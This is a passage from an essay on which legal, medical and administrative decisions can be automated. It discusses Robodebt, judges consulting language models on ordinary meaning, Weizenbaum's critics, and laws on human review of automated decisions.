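On this view, Leith's and Moles's objections apply to a simple program used by someone who doesn't realise how much is left to decide. Bench-Capon admitted that Moles's criticism might fairly apply to the original Nationality Act program. He wanted later systems to distinguish between rules that came from legislation and rules that somebody had inferred from past cases, so that users could reject the inferred ones.

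I think this answers the philosophical objection, but it makes the system depend on users knowing that they are making legal decisions. A judge probably knows this, but a clerk with a long queue may think they are only ticking a box.

### Who decides when the system decides?

In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky described police officers, teachers and welfare workers as "street-level bureaucrats". They make so many decisions about individuals that their habits amount to public policy. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argued that these officials had vanished from some large agencies, and that system analysts and software designers were now the key people.

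Their Dutch examples included traffic fines. A police officer who stops a speeding driver can listen to an excuse and give a warning instead of a fine. When a camera photographs the number plate and a computer sends the fine, nobody is there to do this. But someone has still decided how far over the limit a car must be going before the system issues a fine. Whoever sets that figure now has the discretion, and their choice affects every driver. The Imperial College team exercised the same kind of discretion when they chose a date for the abandoned baby.

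Bovens and Zouridis saw real advantages in the change and wrote that information technology had all but perfected the implementation of the law.

They worried about the designers' power, which the usual checks on officials did not cover, and about fairness in difficult cases. In a later chapter, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) described organisations that had stopped relying on human judgement in individual cases.

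Leaving interpretation to officials can produce inconsistent decisions. Bench-Capon recalls a British disability pension for married women who could not do "a substantial amount" of their normal household duties. The drafters deliberately left the phrase loose so that officials could consider each woman's circumstances, but decisions varied greatly with the views of whoever handled the claim. A tribunal eventually gave the phrase a more generous meaning than the government had intended, and the government changed the law. A computer applying a single rule would have treated the women alike, though it might have treated them all badly.

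### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme treated hundreds of thousands of people badly in the same way. From 2015 to 2019 the government used it to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. The system compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency, Centrelink, with their employers' reports to the tax office. Centrelink calculated benefits from fortnightly earnings, but the tax figures often covered a whole year. If the reported incomes did not match and the person didn't supply other evidence, the system divided the yearly income evenly across the fortnights.

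Suppose Leah earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost her job, and claimed benefits from January to June. Each half-year contains 13 fortnights.

| | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Leah's real income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Her averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

Leah reported truthfully that she had earned nothing while on benefits, but the averaged figures make it look as if she hid an income of A$1,000 a fortnight. To keep the sums simple, suppose the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would reduce her benefit by A$450, to A$100. Over 13 fortnights, the system would calculate that Leah owed A$5,850, when she owed nothing.

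Leah could resolve this by finding her payslips, which might be several years old and from an employer that had since closed. If she couldn't find them, the debt stood. The rule for abandoned babies gave the person the benefit of missing information, whereas Robodebt counted it against her. Yet the law required the government to establish that a debt existed.

When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this, which it had already agreed to refund. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

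A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet gave no indication of this. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, which he denies. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves while facing such debts.

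Most of the fault lay with the policy, because dividing a year's income by 26 would have been just as unlawful if a clerk had done it by hand. Open texture contributed little to the error, since the law was clear that income in a particular fortnight mattered. A program that applied the legislation to Leah's payslips would have found no debt. In this respect Robodebt is an awkward example for critics of automated rules, because the government's mistake was to replace the legal rule with one that was cheaper to administer.

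But automation made the policy possible on that scale. Centrelink staff had sometimes used averaging before, but they had usually investigated first, for instance by asking the employer for records. They examined about 20,000 cases a year, and the automated system at its peak sent about that many letters in a week. Removing the staff's enquiries saved money but also removed the stage at which someone was likely to notice that Leah had been out of work.

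In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal against his decisions or stop the scheme. It conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato.

Robodebt therefore fits Bovens and Zouridis's account only in part. Discretion moved away from the staff who dealt with claimants, but senior officials and ministers, more than software designers, made the important choices. The Commission recommended that the government make the rules in its automated systems available to independent experts. That would help with Robodebt's particular fault, because a lawyer comparing the averaging rule with the legislation could have quickly seen that they differed.

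### Asking a language model what a word means

The Nationality Act program relied on a person to judge whether somebody was "settled". A language model can read the file and suggest an answer, and some American judges have begun to consult models about what words mean.

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a landscaper installed a ground-level trampoline in a customer's garden, and a child was injured on it. The landscaper's insurer refused to defend him because it did not regard the work as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether it was, and both answered yes. In a separate opinion, he described the experiment and argued that models might help judges find the ordinary meaning of words because they are trained on an enormous amount of ordinary writing. Later that year, the question in *United States v. Deleon*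 was whether a robber who points a gun at a cashier has "physically restrained" the cashier. Newsom asked three models ten times each for the ordinary meaning of that phrase. The answers varied in detail but gave the same basic meaning, and Newsom thought a group of people would produce roughly the same pattern.

The court decided the trampoline case on other grounds. The landscaper had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment, and under Alabama law the application was part of the policy. The models gave a reasonable answer to Newsom's question, but he hadn't asked them which text mattered, and deciding that is part of interpretation. A current model with the complete file would very likely have found the application, so the case is more a reason to be careful about what one asks a model than evidence of what models can't do.

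Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams tested Hart's own example in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (2024). They asked an OpenAI model whether various objects were vehicles, running each prompt 100 times, and compared its answers with a survey of more than 2,800 English speakers. Some wordings of the question worked badly, and they needed the survey to find one that produced answers close to people's.

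Studies in 2025 confirmed that the problem was general. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, Jonathan Choi found that models' legal interpretations changed a lot with the phrasing of the prompt and the choice of model. A judge who wanted a particular result could keep rephrasing the question until the model gave it. Choi also found that the training that turns a raw model into a helpful chatbot can move its answers away from how people use words, which weakens Newsom's main reason for consulting a model. In *Not Ready for the Bench*, Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues found that changing the format of a question could reverse the answer, and that models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's.

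These are good reasons not to rely on one answer to one prompt. They are a weaker argument against models in general, because the models in these studies are now old and people's survey answers also depend on the wording. Judges also choose between dictionary definitions and seldom report the ones they rejected. A judge who publishes the prompts at least allows the other side to try different ones.

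### Posner and Saran's "Judge AI"

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an imaginary appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in a previous experiment. The experiment varied whether the defendant was a sympathetic figure and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Sympathy had influenced the judges, but precedent had made little difference. GPT-4o followed precedent and was not influenced by sympathy, much as law students had done in an earlier version of the experiment. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to decide more like the judges, without success.

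*Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested GPT-5 on a case about which state's law should apply after a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the 61 federal judges who had decided the same case did so about half the time.

These results weaken the view that only people can apply law properly. The experiments suggest that Leith was right to think that outcomes depended on the judge, but this dependence harms someone who loses a case because the judge disliked him. If the town with the park wants its rules applied as written, a model may now do this better than a judge.

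It is harder to say whether the judges' departures from precedent were mistakes. Some may have been errors or favouritism, while others may have been attempts to avoid an unjust result, as Fuller wanted judges to do with the truck. The experiments can show how often a judge departed from the law but not which departures were wise. They also supplied the facts and arguments in a finished file, so the model did not have to decide whether a witness was lying, which constantly worried the barristers in Leith's interviews.

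### Is the output an interpretation?

A language model that reads a policy, finds the relevant clause and explains how it applies to a trampoline has done much of what a junior lawyer does when a partner asks for an interpretation. The objection that the model only predicts likely words was more persuasive when the predictions were poor. Fuller's truck is a poor test because it appears in so many law textbooks that a model was probably trained on it, but models also deal sensibly with newly invented examples.

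A better objection, made by James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2025), is that even if a model's answers were perfectly consistent, its users would still have to show that the answers measure what is legally relevant. A survey can directly measure how ordinary people understand "landscaping", and a model is at best a cheaper substitute. But no survey can settle what the word should mean in this policy, given what both sides knew. A model can generate an argument about that, and the court has to decide whether the argument is sound.

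In that second role, it doesn't matter much whether the model understands the word as a person does. Judges already hear arguments from paid advocates and check the reasoning against the documents. But a model's answer lacks legal authority. Newsom's opinion counted because he was a judge, and the parties could challenge his reasons in a higher court.

Unlike Newsom, an agency that used a model to decide claims would apply one prompt, written by its staff, to explain what "settled" or "substantial" means for every claimant. Choi's results suggest that a small change in the prompt's wording could alter many decisions, even though no legislator had voted on that wording and few claimants would see it.

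## Which decisions should stay with human interpreters?

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make legal and psychiatric decisions and might sometimes reach the correct one, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He would have objected to an agency letting one model interpret "substantial" for every claimant, even though the model might well give more consistent answers than the agency's staff.

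Weizenbaum was reacting partly to his own program ELIZA, published in 1966, which held a typed conversation by turning the user's sentences into questions and prompts. Its best-known version imitated a therapist who mostly repeats what the patient says. Angus (1979), in *Wisdom and Machines*, explains that Weizenbaum chose this kind of therapist because the patient would supply all the knowledge of the world that the conversation needed. Some people confided in the program anyway, and the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby suggested that such programs could take over part of a therapist's work. In a passage that Datamuseum.dk reprints, Weizenbaum says he had thought a therapist must share the patient's experience of a problem and understand it through empathy, and had not imagined that a practising psychiatrist would want to replace this with technique.

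Weizenbaum's book makes two separate arguments. The first is that nobody knows how to make computers wise, so "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". This argument would lapse if somebody found a way. The second is that people become less than whole persons in their own eyes when a machine deals with their deepest troubles, and a cleverer machine would not remove that objection. *What computers shouldn't do*, a set of teaching notes from the University of St Andrews, lists legal cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among the decisions Weizenbaum wanted to reserve for people.

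### McCarthy, Buchanan and the meaning of "cure"

In his review, *An Unreasonable Book* (1976), John McCarthy called Weizenbaum's book moralistic and incoherent. Weizenbaum had quoted him as asking what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy stood by the question, provided that it referred to what we could *eventually* tell a computer. He also saw no good objection to a computer therapist if it cured people.

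Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, replied that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the brain, also "cures" some mental disorders. He feared that a patient in the care of a machine would come to see himself as an object, much as some surgeons come to see their patients. He denied having set any limit on computers' reasoning power. He claimed that a computer gets its knowledge from a life unlike a person's, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human concerns.

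McCarthy answered in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976) that lobotomy is not a cure if it destroys part of the personality. This reply is stronger than it looks because it turns Weizenbaum's fear into something researchers can measure. A trial could check whether patients think less of themselves afterwards and count that as a side effect. But Weizenbaum also feared a change in how a whole culture sees human beings, which no trial of individual patients could detect. McCarthy also pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind develop much the same view of the world as everyone else, but this reply is weaker because they have human bodies and families to learn from.

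In 1976 McCarthy thought it was too early to build a computer therapist. Michael Heinz and colleagues tested one in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms of depression fell by about half on average among those who used it, much more than in a comparison group on a waiting list. Users rated their bond with the program about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a therapist. The trial didn't test whether a human therapist would have done better, and clinicians monitored the conversations. Still, it answers McCarthy's practical doubt fairly well. It doesn't address Weizenbaum's moral objection, and some legislators share that objection or a similar one. In August 2025 Illinois prohibited AI systems from providing therapy, though licensed therapists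 may use them for paperwork.

Bruce Buchanan, who had helped to build MYCIN, was more patient with the book than McCarthy. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced it to an argument in three steps:

1. It is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they miss whatever language cannot describe.
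3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy with them.

Buchanan doubted that anyone could apply the first step as it stands. At an election, for example, we want officials to treat us as anonymous ballots. He also warned that the argument, taken far enough, implies that the worst human decision-maker is better than the best possible program. One could add that it would also count against many paper forms, since a clerk who reads only the form misses whatever its boxes leave out.

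Buchanan proposed asking instead how well the people in charge understand the program. He thought a competent manager knows the basis of its decisions and remains able and willing to override them, and that a program is less dangerous if it can show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. This describes MYCIN's WHY command quite closely, so Buchanan was recommending his own design. He also disliked Weizenbaum's appeal to an inner voice that tells scientists when to refuse, because other people can't hear that voice and the public needs reasons it can examine.

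Two other readers accepted parts of the conclusion without the moral argument. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT, wrote that a judge or a psychiatrist must share a great deal of culture with the person in front of them, and that computers were unsuitable for the technical reason that they did not. Technical limits can change, and a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing now shares much more of that culture. The geneticist Lederberg (1976), who had helped to start DENDRAL, thought compassion and judgement require having been human and having shared love. He added that we should hold human leaders to the same standard, which would disqualify some of them.

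Weizenbaum explains what calculation is and what it leaves out but, as Angus noticed, gives almost no positive account of judgement. For anyone running an office, this is the gap that matters most, because without such an account a hospital or a court can agree to reserve the "tasks that demand wisdom" for people and still not know which tasks those are.

### Care

Winograd has offered the simplest test, which is whether a decision requires care. In a Boston Review forum, *The AI We Deserve* (2024), the writer Evgeny Morozov criticised AI's fixation on efficiency and proposed a more playful and exploratory kind of computing. Winograd replied in an essay, *Machines of Caring Grace*, that the choice between efficiency and play leaves out care. He quoted the philosopher John Haugeland, who said that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". Winograd thinks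 this is as true of language models as it was of expert systems. He does not consider care a kind of intelligence, so making a system more intelligent would not make it care.

In the essay, Winograd also extends his earlier comparison with bureaucracy. He writes that an official bound by the rules has no room to care about your life, and that someone deliberately designed her job that way. He doesn't expect government control to fix this, given what many governments are like.

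A year later, in a talk whose slides are titled *What's up with AI* (2025), he showed a list of ten things that might distinguish people from computers, including consciousness, understanding and autonomy, and then added "care" as his own answer. His list of present dangers included "abandoning responsibility". He has since told The Almanac, a Californian newspaper, that people shouldn't use AI "in those cases where human care is really what matters". He added that AI is tremendously useful for many other things, and that whether it improves jobs or destroys them is a business decision.

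This rule for sorting decisions is hard to apply to kidney transplants. Almost nothing could matter more to a patient waiting for one than human care, yet Britain and the United States rank the people on the waiting list largely by formula, using facts such as tissue match and time spent waiting. They do this because surgeons care about their own patients, and a surgeon who moved a favourite up the list would do so at the expense of someone she had never met. We can't tell from Winograd's sentence whether a given decision is more like treating a patient, where care is essential, or ranking the waiting list, where it is a hazard.

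Machines might also come to care. Epoché Magazine (2023) published a reply to Haugeland arguing that builders could make models more responsible by strengthening their capacity to heed time, limits and the complexity of the world. *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* points out that a machine able to care might not care about us or about what we care about. A machine that sincerely cared about other things would be a worse adviser than an indifferent one that does as we ask. So Winograd's argument requires a particular kind of care, from someone who shares enough of our situation.

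### Reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, who had told the 1985 panel about the gap between a program's model and the world, developed this idea further in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a tribute by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell after his death, summarises the book's main ideas. Smith used "reckoning" for the calculating power in which AI systems excel. By "judgement" he meant deliberation that is fair-minded, fits the situation, and rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. In his view, a system that judges must be able to distinguish the world from its own representation of it, and the difference must matter to it.

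The Greenland radar, an example from Smith's earlier work, is a fair illustration. A reckoning system that reports missiles works correctly if its output follows from its input, but the officers cared whether there were any missiles. Smith said he was terrified that people would rely on reckoning where judgement is needed, and that they would be so impressed by it that they would expect people to think that way too.

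Smith believed that neither deep learning nor any approach then on the horizon would produce genuine intelligence, and Mitchell thinks AI research has still barely begun to deal with judgement. The proofs of 2026 don't refute this, because Smith could class them as very great feats of reckoning. But if no performance could ever count as judgement, the theory can't help us predict which tasks a system will do badly, and that is mostly what a hospital wants to know.

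An AI system to which nothing matters now helps to find more cancers in mammograms with less work. In 1990 most people would have said that reading a mammogram takes judgement, because a radiologist who sees a faint shadow has to decide whether to call the woman back, knowing that she is waiting for the answer. Either the task was always reckoning, and nobody knew until a machine did it, or a task that seems to need judgement can sometimes be done without it. In both cases, nobody could have used the distinction between reckoning and judgement to decide beforehand whether to buy the system.

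Smith's distinction helps more with the work surrounding a task than with the task itself. For example, someone committed to the patients has to notice that a new scanner makes every image slightly darker, and care enough to stop the clinic.

### Individual justice

An older legal test is whether an official should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls this individual justice and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. An algorithm that learns from old cases must treat a new claimant as a member of a class, such as tenants under 25 with two missed payments, and adding facts only makes the class smaller. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, makes a similar complaint about courts that use predictive algorithms. The authority of such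 predictions comes from patterns in a population, whereas the law's authority over a defendant has traditionally depended on careful attention to that defendant.

People generalise too. A magistrate who has seen two hundred burglars can't judge the next one without preconceptions. But magistrates, unlike formulas, could respond to a fact that nobody had listed in advance. Language models have narrowed this difference, since they can read a defendant's letter and take account of something unique in it. What remains of Binns's argument probably concerns what we owe one another more than which facts the decision-maker can take in. A defendant may feel entitled to the attention of someone who could imagine being on trial themselves.

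American asylum cases show how unequal the results of individual hearings can be. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared the decisions of immigration judges. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same building granted it to 88%. Each applicant had an individual hearing before a human judge. The applicants' merits can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so for many of them the outcome depended on which judge they got. Anyone who insists on individual justice has to say how much of this variation is acceptable, since the principle doesn't set a limit.

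### Someone who gives reasons

Another approach considers what the losing side is owed. If a person with authority has to explain a refusal, the claimant can point out a mistake, and a superior can ask whether the explanation is sound. This is consistent with Winograd and Flores's argument that programs cannot make commitments. Kuipers made a practical version of that argument in 1976, saying that some human must answer for anything a machine does until we know what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility.

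A judge's written reasons are not fully dependable, because they might be the best argument for a conclusion the judge had already reached rather than a record of how the judge decided. In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges* (1977), the law professor Anthony D'Amato used the idea of a computer judge to test whether we can have the rule of law and not the rule of persons. He remarked that judges are exceptionally good at rationalising their results.

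Juries fit the criterion worst of all. An English or American jury can send a defendant to prison for life without giving reasons, and nobody may punish the jurors for a wrong verdict. Few people think this is a reason to abolish juries. They trust juries because the jurors are ordinary citizens who sat through the trial, had to agree with each other and have careers that don't depend on the verdict. These are good grounds for trust, but they have little to do with having an accountable person explain the decision. This suggests that explanations matter most where one official decides alone, many times a week, with nobody watching.

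### What can't be undone

Weizenbaum proposed his own criterion for research that scientists should refuse. Downes summarises it as two tests: whether the very idea ought to disgust any civilised person, and whether the work would have side effects that are irreversible and not entirely foreseeable. Weizenbaum's example for the second test was speech recognition, which he expected governments to use to listen in on telephone calls. Lederberg thought that fear was reasonable but noted that speech recognition could also free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words. It has since given deaf people live captions as well. Buchanan objected that almost any research worth doing has side effects nobody can foresee.

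Whether a mistake can be undone is a better test for single decisions than for whole fields of research. A bank can unblock a card within hours if a program blocks it by mistake. But removing a kidney is permanent, so having a person check a program's recommendation to operate is worth the delay.

An implanted defibrillator is a counterexample. When it detects a deadly heart rhythm, it shocks the heart within seconds, with no doctor involved. It has to act alone because the patient could die before a doctor responded. Robodebt shows the opposite problem. A demand for money is easy to reverse on paper, but the refunds could not undo years of fear, or the deaths that the Royal Commission heard about. Officials who ask whether they can correct a decision should also ask how long the correction would take and what will have happened to the person by then.

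### Huq's doubts

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined the possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and found none sufficient. Machines are often more accurate across the population. People have an interest in taking part in decisions and hearing the reasons for them, but human officials often offer little of either. Human decisions are also not reliably more individual or better reasoned. Huq thought that harms to society as a whole didn't justify a general right either.

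Huq would instead give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A risk score is calibrated if, among people with a score of 20%, about 20% later do what it predicts. Calibration alone would guarantee little, because a score that assigned every prisoner the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless. The right is worth having only if a court can also examine how well the system distinguishes high-risk people from low-risk people and whom its mistakes hurt.

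His argument is persuasive against a right that covers every decision. Some decisions might still belong with a person, since reasons that fail for loans might hold for prison sentences. Critics can also question his criteria. If being heard by a person matters in itself, the fact that many officials listen badly doesn't defeat the claim, since one might respond by making them listen better.

### Where laws draw the line

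Legislators have mostly avoided the philosophy and picked features that a court can check.

In Germany, the answer depends on the kind of legal power involved, however good the software is. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and the official has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". A margin of assessment covers evaluations that courts will not fully redo, such as an examiner's opinion of a candidate. Many vague legal terms fall outside both categories because German courts review their meaning in full, so the section doesn't reserve all interpretation for people. It also applies only to full automation, so an official can satisfy it by signing whatever the computer drafts.

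The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, uses a decision's effect on the individual as its test. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant consequences for them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases where legislation permits it, but under most of these the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. Tech Policy Press, in *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, says this approach reflects a misconception about how human judgement works alongside an automated system. The word "solely" is a weakness, because a company could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve".

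The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave her a score. SCHUFA said that it only calculated scores and the lender decided. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This fits the evidence on oversight rather well, since the test is where the outcome was settled rather than who signed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

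The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. High-risk systems include those that help courts interpret facts and law. According to the preamble, a human must still make the final decision in court, though a preamble guides interpretation and doesn't create a duty by itself. The design requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

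Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Since the main changes of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect in February 2026, organisations may make most significant decisions by computer alone. They must tell the person affected and let them comment, ask for human intervention and challenge the result. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records. In practice, a human now often becomes involved only after the decision, and only if the person affected asks.

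Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed professional who is competent in the clinical question must make that decision. The tool must also take account of the patient's own history and may not rely only on group data, a requirement close to Binns's idea of individual justice.

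This protects patients only if the professional spends enough time on each case. Citing internal documents from the insurer Cigna, ProPublica reported in 2023 that the company's doctors had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, signing each refusal after an average of 1.2 seconds.

### Utah moves the other way

Utah has started to let physicians step back from reviewing some AI prescribing decisions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a state-approved pilot in which Nolla Health's AI system writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions after they are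 made, and later checks only a weekly sample. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

Utah bases its decision on how the system has performed so far, roughly as Huq recommends, rather than on the kind of task, as Weizenbaum did. The state has also chosen a mild condition and a small set of reversible treatments, so a mistake should usually result in a rash and a change of cream.

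These numbers would be less reassuring for a stronger drug. If a harm affects a share *p* of patients, the chance that none of the first *n* patients suffers it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *n* = 500, that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.006, so a perfect record with 500 patients is compatible with a harm that affects one patient in 170. That may be good enough for acne cream. For a drug that could stop somebody's heart, the state would need many thousands of closely reviewed cases before it gave up control, so the schedule would have to be longer.

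### Four decisions

The criteria can be tested on a tax calculation, a request to write off a debt because of hardship, a diagnosis and a parole hearing. The last row of the table adds what Huq would ask about first.

| | Tax calculation | Hardship claim | Diagnosis | Parole hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Program | Person | Person, when telling and treating the patient | Person |
| Ethical commitment | Program | Person | Unclear | Person |
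| Individual justice | Program, if the facts are ordinary | Person | Unclear | Person |
| Someone who gives reasons | Program, with an official to appeal to | Person | Person | Person |
| Reversibility | Program | Depends how long the claimant can wait | Depends on the treatment | Person |
| Accuracy | Program | No agreed measure | Often the program | Program |

Tax assessment is easy to leave to a computer, because most people would rather have the right figure than a sympathetic one, and a refund with interest corrects most errors. The taxpayer does the interpreting earlier, when deciding whether a spare room counts as an office, for example. German tax law handles this well by letting taxpayers bring in a human interpreter when they have something to explain. A tax office may assess a return by computer alone unless there is reason for an official to look at it, and one such reason is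 that the taxpayer has written something in a box meant for unusual circumstances.

Nearly every consideration favours leaving hardship decisions to a person. Suppose a self-employed plumber owes the tax office €1,900 and asks it to cancel the debt because her van has broken down and she can't work without it. No later event would prove the official right or wrong, so there is no outcome for a formula to predict more accurately. Someone has to decide what counts as hardship in her case and be able to defend that decision to the taxpayers who did pay.

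Having officials decide every claim can take too long. If 1,000 people apply and the office can deal with 20 claims a day, the last of them waits 50 working days, by which time the plumber may have lost her customers. California's approach suggests letting the program grant claims but not refuse them. If it could grant the 600 clearest claims at once, the longest wait would fall to 20 days. The office would pay some undeserving claims. Officials might also come to assume that the other 400 were doubtful because the program hadn't granted them, which would be unfair to those applicants. Germany's section 35a would forbid the arrangement, because cancelling a debt is discretionary whether the claim is granted or refused. For claims that are urgent and not very large, the Californian approach seems better.

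A diagnosis involves two decisions, whether a lump in the neck is cancer and what to do about it. Whether it is cancer has a true answer, so a hospital that left this question to a doctor less accurate than the program, out of respect for human judgement, would harm patients. The choice of what to do also depends on the patient's life. Some small thyroid cancers grow so slowly that doctors can safely watch them for years, whereas an operation carries a slight risk of damaging a nerve that controls the voice. A singer and an accountant with identical scans might sensibly choose differently. The patient is therefore the most important interpreter here, and she needs a person, or perhaps a program, to help her think the choice through.

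The criteria conflict in parole decisions. The prisoner wants to be heard, the victims may too, and a mistake can keep him in prison for years or lead to someone else being harmed. Every criterion in the table except accuracy favours a human decision-maker. But formulas have predicted reoffending at least as well as people since the 1920s, and a board that ignores them will keep some harmless prisoners inside and release some dangerous ones.

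Louisiana resolved the conflict entirely in the formula's favour. A 2024 law made prisoners ineligible for parole unless a computer program rated their risk as low. In 2025 ProPublica described Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old in a wheelchair, whom the program had rated a moderate risk. It relied on facts such as his work history before prison and his age at first arrest, and gave him no credit for the courses he had taken inside. His physical condition is an example of Meehl's broken leg, an obvious fact that should override the formula's prediction, but the law had removed the people who could have taken it into account.

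A better division would leave the prediction to the formula and the decision to the board. If the score puts a man's chance of reoffending at 15%, the board must still decide whether that is low enough to release him, given what he did, what he might do and how long he has served. Two boards could accept the same figure and disagree about releasing him, and more data on reoffending would not show which was right. The board should also be free to depart from the score, as long as it explains why and tracks how its exceptions turn out. A prisoner like Alexander would then get a hearing before people with the power to release him.
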